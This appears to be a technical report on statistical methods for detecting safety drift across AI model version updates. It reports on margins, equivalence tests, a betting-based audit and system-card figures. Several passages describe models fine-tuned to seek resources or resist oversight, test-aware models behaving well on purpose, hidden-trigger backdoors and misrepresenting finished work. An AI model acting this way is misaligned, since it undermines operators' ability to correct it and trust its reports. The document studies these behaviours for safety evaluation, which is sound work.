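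Another option is to pool the flips from all categories into one test, as Kübler and colleagues do. This works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything. They also test the worst category separately, which is better at finding a problem confined to one area. A safety tester needs something like the second test, because a serious regression on self-harm could go undetected in a pooled test that includes thousands of prompts about spam.

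Splitting the results by category also leaves few prompts in each. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, so exact methods are safer for small categories.

### Flips that cancel out

The matched test detects only a net change, so it can miss many changes that cancel out. If 40 prompts turn unsafe and another 40 turn safe, the unsafe rate stays the same and McNemar's z is zero, but the update has changed the outcome on 80 prompts.

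Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic that captures this:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

In the worked example above, D is 42 out of 1,000, or 4.2%, while the net change is 1.8 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero is not itself a failure, because some flips are improvements, and suggest using D to find requests that someone should inspect. D also does not measure changes within an outcome. For example, it stays the same if both versions give an unsafe answer but the new one includes far more dangerous detail.

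Software testers often care most about negative flips, where something that used to work stops working. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of negative flips by the number of items the old version got right. In the worked example, that is 30 out of 950, or 3.2%. They studied real updates to open models and found that no single warning sign, such as low confidence in an answer, reliably predicted which items would go from right to wrong. So a customer can't easily tell which prompts an update will break without running them.

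The evidence on how often flips cancel comes mostly from tests of skill. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of small open models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question ten times. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if the number of correct answers moved by more than the estimated measurement noise.

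| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject that lost ground | Physics | Law |

A physics student who moved to Llama 3.1 would probably have had a worse model, even though both updates look like small improvements. Asking each question only once can also mislead. For the Llama pair, a comparison of single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

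The amount of churn is less certain than the table suggests. For both pairs, a shift of two answers out of ten was enough to exceed the study's stated noise threshold. An unchanged model that gets a question right half the time would shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons. The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent, since one total implies that 30% of questions changed instead of 21%. Much of the change must still be real, because half of the changed Qwen questions shifted by at least nine answers out of ten.

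Compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, produces a similar pattern. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models scored the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

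Safety behaviour may flip less often than answers to exam questions. If nearly all of a model's answers are safe, few unsafe ones can turn safe, so these flips can cancel only a few in the other direction. Cancelling is a bigger concern on sets of difficult prompts, where unsafe answers are common.

### Declaring a margin

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of 1,000 prompts before an update and 94% of 1,000 afterwards. The p-value is 0.33 and the confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +1 points. The change is not significant, but the new version could still be three points worse, so the tester can't claim that its safety is unchanged.

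To support such a claim, the tester has to declare a margin, the largest worsening they will accept, before running the test. A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof: its null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie above minus the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval that reaches −3 fails.

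An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions, so a version that is safer by more than the limit also fails. Researchers usually run it as two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

Significance and the margin are separate matters, and all four combinations can occur. The examples below use a 2-point margin and 95% intervals.

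| Safe rate, old → new | Prompts | Interval for the change, in points | Significant change? | Within the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% → 94% | 1,000 for each version, unmatched | −3.0 to +1.0 | No | Not shown |
| 95% → 94% | The same 1,000, of which 15 turn unsafe and 5 turn safe | −1.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 95% → 92% | 1,000 for each version, unmatched | −5.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Not shown |
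| 95% → 95% | 5,000 for each version, unmatched | −0.9 to +0.9 | No | Yes |

In the second row, the new version is almost certainly worse, but almost certainly by no more than 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026) gives a real example, comparing models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean. Matched tests found a difference between the languages for four models, but it was never more than 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

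The number of matched prompts needed for a non-inferiority test with 80% power, when the two versions are in fact equally safe, is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

With a flip rate of 4.2% and a margin of 2 points, a matched test needs about 650 prompts. An unmatched test of a model with a 5% unsafe rate would need about 1,470 per version. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of prompts needed. Keeping the margin at 2 points has the same effect if the model has truly worsened by 1 point, because only 1 point then separates the true change from the margin.

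Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, but it gives too few prompts for them. An equivalence test has to show that the new version is neither much worse nor much better than the old one, and with 650 prompts it would do so only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula restores 80% power and raises the number of prompts needed to about 900.

Declared margins are still rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original and found that none had stated a margin in advance. Announcements of new versions often rely instead on the absence of a significant difference. For example, OpenAI used "comparably" to mean "with no significant difference" in an August update on GPT-5.6.

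Choosing a margin takes judgement, and a figure from another field may not be suitable. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it studied were 30 to 48 points apart, and repeats the analysis with 3 and 7 points to check whether the choice affects the results. This is sensible for comparing groups of models, but for a single model with an unsafe rate of 2%, a 5-point margin would allow the rate to more than triple, and NOLLI's 10-point margin would allow it to rise almost sixfold.

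### An audit of AI essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied an equivalence test to a series of version updates. Twelve AI models, including five pairs of older and newer models, graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and each model graded every essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, though the evidence for that timing comes from the project's own records.

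The study measured each grader's severity on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000 and its agreement with human scores. It used quadratic weighted kappa for agreement, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity but leave agreement equivalent within a margin of 0.02.

| Update | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in agreement |
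| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five updates changed severity by more than chance would explain. To allow for the five comparisons, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the direction of the changes many times and recorded the largest average shift each time. A shift counted as real only if it exceeded 99% of those maximums.

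None of the updates passed the equivalence test, but they failed for different reasons. Agreement clearly changed by more than the margin in both Sonnet updates and the Nova update. Opus missed by 0.001, and its interval suggests a real but small decline. Llama's interval includes both zero and changes larger than the margin, so its test was inconclusive.

Two of the clear failures were improvements. Nova Lite, the only model in the study to get an update within the same low-priced product line, agreed much more closely with human graders after its update. It still failed because an equivalence test does not distinguish between better and worse.

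Essay grading isn't a safety behaviour. All the models also ran on a single cloud service, so changes in how the service ran them could have contributed to the score differences. The audit matters for safety testing mainly because testers often use AI models as graders, and a change of grader can make an unchanged model look less safe. If a tester replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 halfway through a project like this one, the average score would fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good.

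Checking for a change takes fewer essays when the old and new versions grade the same ones. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays this way would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100 essays.

### Where to set the threshold

Kübler and colleagues argue against fixed cut-offs, such as ignoring any fall in accuracy of up to 2 points. That rule would have missed a compressed model in their experiments that lost 0.8 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A rule that flags any model with 5% or more flips would have wrongly flagged a version with 8.7% flips and no loss of accuracy. The researchers would instead flag any fall that a sound test can detect, though they accept that a slightly worse model may still be worth using if it is much cheaper to run.

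Singh objects that this rule makes the verdict depend on the size of the test. Almost nothing is detectable with few prompts, so a provider could avoid an unfavourable result by running a small evaluation, while even a trivial change becomes statistically significant with enough prompts. A margin reverses the incentive, because a provider that wants to claim a new version is as safe as the old one has to collect enough data to show it.

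The disagreement arises partly because people are testing different things. Kübler and colleagues mainly consider technical changes that are meant to preserve a model's quality, so any real loss may point to a fault. A new version is a different model, and some of its behaviour will almost certainly have changed. A margin is therefore more useful as the main criterion for version updates, with statistically significant changes inside it also reported. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) builds a similar tolerance into a test that runs continuously as responses arrive.

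When updates are frequent, a margin can allow small increases in the unsafe rate to add up. If each version may be up to 2 points worse than its predecessor, five updates that each add 1.5 points would all be acceptable, but the unsafe rate would have risen by 7.5 points. A tester can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed baseline, such as the first version the customer approved.

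A single margin for every behaviour would also treat very different harms alike. For failures whose cost can reasonably be expressed in money, such as a refund issued by mistake, Abbas and colleagues suggest multiplying that cost by the probability of the failure. For severe harms, they would set a maximum probability that applies regardless of benefits elsewhere. A model that became much more helpful would still fail if it gave dangerous medical advice more often than the limit allowed. They warn that a company deploying a model has an interest in loose limits and should not set them alone.

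Volume matters too, especially for cheaper tiers, which may handle far more requests than the flagship. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the unsafe rate would add 10,000 unsafe answers a day for a model that handles 10 million daily requests, while a rise of 2 percentage points would add 2,000 for one that handles 100,000. This supports a narrower margin for the busier model. The calculation only works with rates from ordinary use, not from deliberately difficult prompts. Setting margins by volume also gives little protection to people who use a less popular model or language, so Abbas and colleagues would require the limits on severe harm to hold for each affected group as well as on average.

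Opinions also differ on whether improvements should count. Kübler and colleagues chose a one-sided test because it detects losses more easily. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats improvements differently from losses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies can be excused from publishing certain safety summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer". A non-inferiority test fits that wording if someone decides how much less safe a model can be and still count as "similarly safe".

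A two-sided equivalence test suits customers who have built a system around a model's existing behaviour, since even an improvement may force them to adjust that system. For example, a company that sends every refused request to a human reviewer could be overwhelmed if a new version refused twice as often. Whichever test they choose, testers can set one margin for harmful compliance and another for needless refusal, and require the new version to stay within both, so that a model can't pass just by refusing more.

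## Experiments in which the change is known in advance

When a tester finds no difference between two versions of a commercial model, either the behaviour stayed the same or the test was too weak to detect the change. An outsider can't tell which, because only the provider knows what it changed. Positive results are hard to confirm for the same reason. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) flagged 37 changes in models served by seven companies, but could only call them "suspected". Two companies told the researchers they could not share details.

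Testers can first try the test on a model they have changed on purpose, which can expose blind spots. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three ways of detecting a swapped model. None reliably detected when two of the models, Gemma and Mistral, were running in 8-bit compressed form. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) varies the size of the deliberate change to find the smallest one its method can detect. These methods test only whether a model changed, not whether it became less safe.

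### Checking the test against itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) describes checks developed while studying ways to run a model more cheaply. An AI grader rated answers from 1 to 7, and two sets of answers from the same unmodified model differed by only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). Kaplan also tested a shortcut that should, in theory, leave output quality unchanged. The test exposed two faults in the experiment's code that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

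In October 2026 Kaplan adapted the method to safety-relevant behaviour, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The study used three sets of questions:

- self-interest: does the model turn down resources, access or influence that its task does not need? (30 questions)
- oversight: does it accept that its operator may stop or modify it? (30 questions)
- harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions from HarmBench, a public test set)

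Each question in the first two sets, which Kaplan calls a stem, is worded six ways, so each set has 180 prompts. A separate AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the replies, and hedged answers counted as failures. Kaplan reports the "aligned rate", which is 100% minus the unsafe rate.

For the null test, every model answered every prompt twice. Nothing changed between the two runs, so any gap was noise. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. For oversight, the interval excluded zero in one case, and for harmful requests in none.

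Kaplan then worked out where the variability came from. In the six self-interest comparisons that the paper breaks down, the grader contributed 2% to 16% of it and the models' randomness contributed 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between questions. When the grader scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. A tester who wants more precision should therefore usually add more questions rather than use a better grader.

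A consistent grader can still be wrong. Kaplan argues that if it makes the same errors on both versions, they mostly cancel in the comparison, so the grader need not be more capable than the model it grades. That argument fails if the grader can't recognise the new behaviour.

### Adding a known amount of harmful training

Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Only Qwen has a phase in which it can reason step by step before answering. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

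The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. This matters because even harmless training can change behaviour. After this training, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, was 31 points lower. If Kaplan had used the unmodified models as the baseline, he would have attributed these drops to the harmful advice too.

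The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.842 in the sample-size formula. The table shows this change in percentage points for three comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
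| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Measurements were most precise for Qwen with reasoning on because it gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for random variation. Llama gave that answer only about 63% of the time. A tester would need 50 to 140 questions instead of 30 to detect a 5-point change on the noisier models. The harmful-request set is the closest of the three to an ordinary safety test, and it was the least precise.

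With reasoning on, fully harmful training lowered Qwen's aligned rate on self-interest from 96.6% to 84.5% and its refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.6% to 62.3%. Its aligned rate on oversight fell only from 88.5% to 85.8%, a drop Kaplan treats as suggestive at most.

An average over many behaviours could have hidden this damage. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score fell by 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

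### What happened when Qwen stopped reasoning

The next table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice. Brackets give 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 [−2.3, +2.6] | −4.7 | not tested |
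| 50% | −0.9 [−3.3, +1.5] | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 [−3.2, +1.4] | −30.4 [−39.7, −21.2] | −18.6 [−26.4, −10.0] |
| 90% | −8.7 [−13.6, −4.2] | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 [−16.5, −7.9] | −42.9 [−53.5, −31.7] | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a change that grew with the share of harmful answers. The pattern was the same for medical advice. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

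With reasoning on, the 75% model would even have passed an equivalence test, because its 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, well inside the 5-point limit that Kaplan uses as a reference. The interval is a little too narrow, because it leaves out differences between servers, which reached 3 points for identical models. Kaplan also did not set the limit before taking the measurements. But neither problem could explain a 30-point fall.

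The test neither detected a change in the 25% model with reasoning off nor ruled out a change of 5 points. The 90% interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3 points.

A little reasoning was enough to mask most of the change. In a separate run that limited the length of the reasoning, the 75% model's shift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of it, which is a few sentences. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to mask some of the shift, but the effect was smaller and less certain.

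Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. Only six of the 349 self-interest replies from the 75% model paired misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

Kaplan offers three other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly.
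- Reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to reassert itself.
- Reasoning pushes every version towards the top of the scale, where differences have less room to show.

The last possible cause can't explain most of a 30-point gap. If the first is the main cause, the effect may be weaker after a provider's own update, since providers can train on reasoning as well as answers. Kaplan suggests repeating the fine-tuning with reasoning included, which would test this directly.

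Kaplan's main experiments may have hidden some of the drift by discarding replies that ran out of tokens and asking the question again. The model trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of prompts, and the model trained on fully harmful advice did so on 40%. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, a shift of about 4 points remained at the 75% share, even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

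### Reasoning effort as a condition of the test

These results matter for cheaper tiers because their buyers may turn reasoning down to save money. The default setting can also differ within one model family. Qwen ships its 9-billion-parameter model with reasoning on and its 0.8-billion-parameter model with reasoning off. A tester who accepts the defaults would be comparing two settings as well as two models.

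A change of setting can look like drift. In the capped runs, the model trained on correct advice scored 84.4% on self-interest with no reasoning and 96.7% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, although its weights were the same. That 12-point difference is as large as the effect of fully harmful training when reasoning was on.

More reasoning does not always make a model safer, so a tester can't correct for a mismatch afterwards. The evidence points in both directions:

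- *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used harmful requests split into fragments. Raising the effort from low to medium increased the share of safe responses from 72% to 91%, and high effort gave 92%.
- *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on three sets of harmful tasks, and all twelve comparisons were worse with reasoning on. The 32-billion-parameter model's misalignment rate on one set was 23% with reasoning and 8% without.
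- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit loopholes in a task. The rate was higher at high effort than at low for every model tested, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases.

*RT-Safe* (2026), which tests agents that have to act in real time, shows how much the baseline matters. The provider's default effort was the lowest tested setting for Sol and the middle one for every other model. Sol's collision count was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at high, so high effort was better than the default but worse than medium.

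A tester should therefore run both versions at the same setting and report which setting was used. Using the same label may not be enough, because "low" can mean a different amount of reasoning after an update. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) argues that providers should specify what each level controls. Until they do, it makes sense to record the number of reasoning tokens as well. If customers use a model in both modes, the tester needs a separate result for each, because a model like Kaplan's 75% model would pass in one and fail badly in the other.

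### A test that can run continuously

Kaplan's method compares two versions once. A customer worried about unannounced changes may want to keep checking, but rerunning an ordinary significance test each time new data arrives causes many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeatedly ran a z-test on simulated streams in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method based on betting raised one on about 3%.

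*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* applies the betting idea to two versions of a model. It works as follows:

1. Send a batch of prompts to the old version and the new one.
2. Score every response from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity.
3. Let a small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, bet on how the two versions' scores differ.
4. Multiply the bettor's "wealth", which starts at 1, by the payoff from each bet.
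5. Report a change if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

For each prompt, the payoff is:

payoff = (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

Here φ is the network's output and ε is the tolerance. The output has to stay between −½ and ½ so that the wealth can't become negative. Suppose first that ε is zero. If the network gives 0.1 to the old version's score and −0.1 to the new one's, the payoff is 1.2. If these outputs are reversed, the payoff is 0.8.

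When the two versions behave identically, the average payoff is 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth will ever reach 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold is 20, and the tester can check after every batch because the limit covers all the checks together. If the behaviour has changed, the network learns to recognise the difference and the wealth compounds. Seventeen payoffs of 1.2 in a row would cross the threshold.

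The tolerance, ε, reduces the payoff of each bet. With ε at 0.076, a payoff of 1.2 falls to about 1.11, and the bettor needs 29 wins in a row instead of 17. When a difference is smaller than the tolerance, the bettor doesn't win enough to make up for this reduction.

Choosing ε is harder than choosing a margin in percentage points, because ε limits the "neural net distance", and few buyers will have a feel for that scale. This distance is the largest average difference between the two versions' scores that a network of the permitted kind could find. The researchers used familiar changes as reference points. For example, changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control how varied and how long its replies are, produced a distance of 0.0038.

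### The toxicity and translation experiments

The researchers tried the test on models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are evidence about the method and not about current models. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each during the fine-tuning. With the tolerance at zero, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. More heavily altered versions needed fewer samples to detect.

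Comparing each original model with itself produced a false alarm in one of 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* also reran a conventional test after each batch, which gave two false alarms in 24 runs each for Llama and Gemma. These counts are too small to show much, since even zero in 24 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 12%. The main support for the method is therefore the mathematical guarantee and larger trials such as Li's.

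In a more realistic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. All five versions became more toxic on average. The test detected all five changes when the tolerance was low, but detected them less often as the researchers raised it, and eventually not at all. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It scored worse than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

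The translation experiment compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. The researchers added worked examples to Llama's prompts and used the resulting change as the tolerance. The examples raised Llama's average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test detected the difference between the models in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples. Because the test responds to any change in the scores, it flagged this improvement just as it would have flagged a decline.

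The same way of setting the tolerance gave the opposite result with larger models. Worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was far looser. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, about 55% above Llama without examples, but the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 samples. A report of "no change beyond tolerance" therefore means little unless it states how large a change the tolerance permits.

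A change in the grader may also cause an alarm. Li checks for this by having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. The model under test does not affect those items, so if their scores change, the grader must have changed. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset.

### From deliberate changes to real updates

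These experiments show what the tests can detect, but they are little evidence of how often providers' updates make cheaper tiers less safe. Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers chose training data that they expected to cause harm. A provider may change the data, the safety training and the model's size at once. Kaplan tested no closed models and no provider updates, and most of the harmful shares come from a single training run.

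The experiments also do not show that smaller models drift more than larger ones. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment by Chua and colleagues in which harmful medical training had much weaker effects on an 8-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion-parameter one. If that pattern held for commercial models, a company's flagship model could be more vulnerable to bad training data than its cheaper one.

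With Qwen's reasoning off, the smallest detectable change more than doubled on self-interest and grew by about half on the other two sets, so a tester with a different model has to repeat the null test instead of relying on Kaplan's figures. Both methods could also miss rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only after a particular phrase, because ordinary prompts would never contain that phrase.

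Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Two AI graders rated how test-like Kaplan's prompts looked, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is some reassurance about accidental changes, but little evidence about a model that behaves well on purpose during a test. Kaplan suggests drawing prompts unpredictably from real use, but had no sample of real users' questions to try this with.

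## What providers report when they update a cheaper tier

A provider knows exactly which versions it is comparing and can test them on conversations with real users, which outsiders can rarely obtain. Providers publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's cards from July to November 2026 cover several updates to Sol, Terra and Luna, but they often compare a new model with something other than its predecessor and rarely give the number of prompts.

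### The August update of Sol and Luna

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in Codex, its coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, so each name now referred to two models. Most of the safety tables in the card for this update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compare the August models with GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced in ChatGPT, and leave out the July versions. These tables show ChatGPT users how their service changed, but not whether Luna became more or less safe between July and August.

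The table gives the rows that moved most, as the percentage of responses graded safe. The prompts were deliberately difficult.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Extremism, text | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Extremism, images | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
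| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, users under 18 | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |

On the main set of disallowed content, OpenAI found that Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and sexual content, while Luna did significantly better on gore. It found no other significant differences for either model. The direction of Luna's change is given only in the table.

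The tables have no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and OpenAI does not name the test behind these verdicts. The sample size can sometimes be inferred from the scores. All 13 text scores for extremism in the July and August cards match multiples of 1/53 after rounding, so that set probably has 53 prompts. If so, GPT-5.5 Instant gave 50 safe answers, Luna 49 and Sol 48. The two-proportion test would have found a significant decline only if Sol had given 43 or fewer. Sol could therefore have given three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-5.5 Instant (9 against 3), and OpenAI would still have called it comparable.

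The wording on users under 18 is puzzling for the opposite reason. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on the tests for this group, yet both new models scored about 17 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on eating disorders. A rise that large would be statistically significant with just over 50 independent prompts per version, so either the test used fewer prompts or the statement does not hold for every row.

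OpenAI describes Luna's worse result on images of extremism as a "minor regression" with "low statistical significance". Luna's unsafe rate was 7.0%, almost four times GPT-5.5 Instant's 1.8%. With about 120 independent prompts per version, a gap of that size would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

OpenAI ran these safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most ChatGPT use happens there. This was sensible, since Kaplan's altered models drifted most with reasoning off.

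Luna can be compared with its July version only in biology, because OpenAI published the missing scores for that area in a later card. Its share of safe answers went from 94.6% in July to 93.7% in August on requests linked to the most severe harms, and from 92.6% to 92.8% on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI doesn't say in the later card which GPT-5.6 Luna it tested, but the card's figures for Sol match the July ones exactly. On this evidence, Luna's refusals in biology barely changed.

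The July launch had also left the cheaper tiers without a proper baseline, because OpenAI compared Terra and Luna with older full-size models such as GPT-5.5 but not with GPT-5.4 mini or nano. Gore was the only kind of disallowed content on which it reported a change, with unsafe rates of 20.0% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Sol, 40.0% for Terra and 41.5% for Luna. These rates are consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If that is the size, the gap from GPT-5.5 is significant for Terra (p = 0.013) and Luna (p = 0.008) but not for Sol (p = 0.22), and the gap between Luna and Sol could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Without a score for nano, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the unsafe rate in Luna's tier rose or had always been this high.

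### Self-harm in simulated conversations

The most serious decline in August was on self-harm. OpenAI tests this with a simulated user who steers the model towards unsafe replies over a long conversation. Each of the user's messages depends on the model's last reply, so problems can build up that a single prompt would miss. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy.

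Sol's score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant regression. Luna's fell almost as far, to 91.1%, but that passage gives no verdict on Luna. The missing verdict can be partly reconstructed by solving the two-proportion formula for the number of cases per version at which a given drop reaches the 5% line:

n = 1.96² × 2p(1−p) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Luna's unsafe rate was 8.9% and GPT-5.5 Instant's was 3.3%, so the pooled rate p is 6.1% and the difference is 5.6 points. The formula gives 3.84 × 2 × 0.061 × 0.939 / 0.056², or about 140 cases. For Sol's slightly larger decline, it gives about 109. If OpenAI used the equivalent of 109 to 140 independent cases, Sol's decline was significant and Luna's was narrowly not significant. With more than 140, both were significant.

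The 140 cases have to be independent, and messages from the same conversation are not. Suppose each conversation contained ten of the model's messages, with a correlation of 0.3 between them (both figures are invented). You would then need 52 conversations, or about 520 messages, to get as much information as 140 independent cases provide.

Whether Luna looks like a step down depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 85.2% after its May update and 96.7% in June, and the switch to Luna reversed about half of that gain. In the July card, Luna scored 90.5% on a test of the same name and Sol scored 85.6%. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its cards, and the reasoning settings may have differed, but these scores don't suggest that the August Luna was worse than the July one. A ChatGPT user who moved from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna probably got a model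 that handled these conversations less safely.

OpenAI replied that it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tested the models on real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Both results could be right, because the simulated users are adversarial and most real users are not. But the online result is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't report how large the test was or what rates it found. In the July card, about 0.02% to 0.03% of ordinary ChatGPT turns broke the mental health policy. An experiment would need almost 120,000 turns per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.02%. ChatGPT has more than enough traffic for that, but a small trial could have missed a doubling.

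### Replaying old conversations

The best evidence in these cards about ordinary use comes from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, which produced the harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took a random sample of past text-only GPT-5.5 conversations and had Sol rewrite the last reply in each. It also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the same replies, so that both models went through the same process, and compared the two models' rates in each category with Fisher's exact test.

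GPT-5.5's rewritten replies also provide a check on the method, because they should break the rules about as often as its real replies did. In the typical category, the two rates differed by a factor of 1.2. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as concealing uncertainty, the typical factor was 1.5, and some gaps were too large to be noise. Comparing one simulation with another removes some of this error, but only if the error affects both models equally.

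OpenAI found two significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content violations rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and mental health violations fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Two changes in misaligned behaviour were also significant. Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented finished work about 30% less often.

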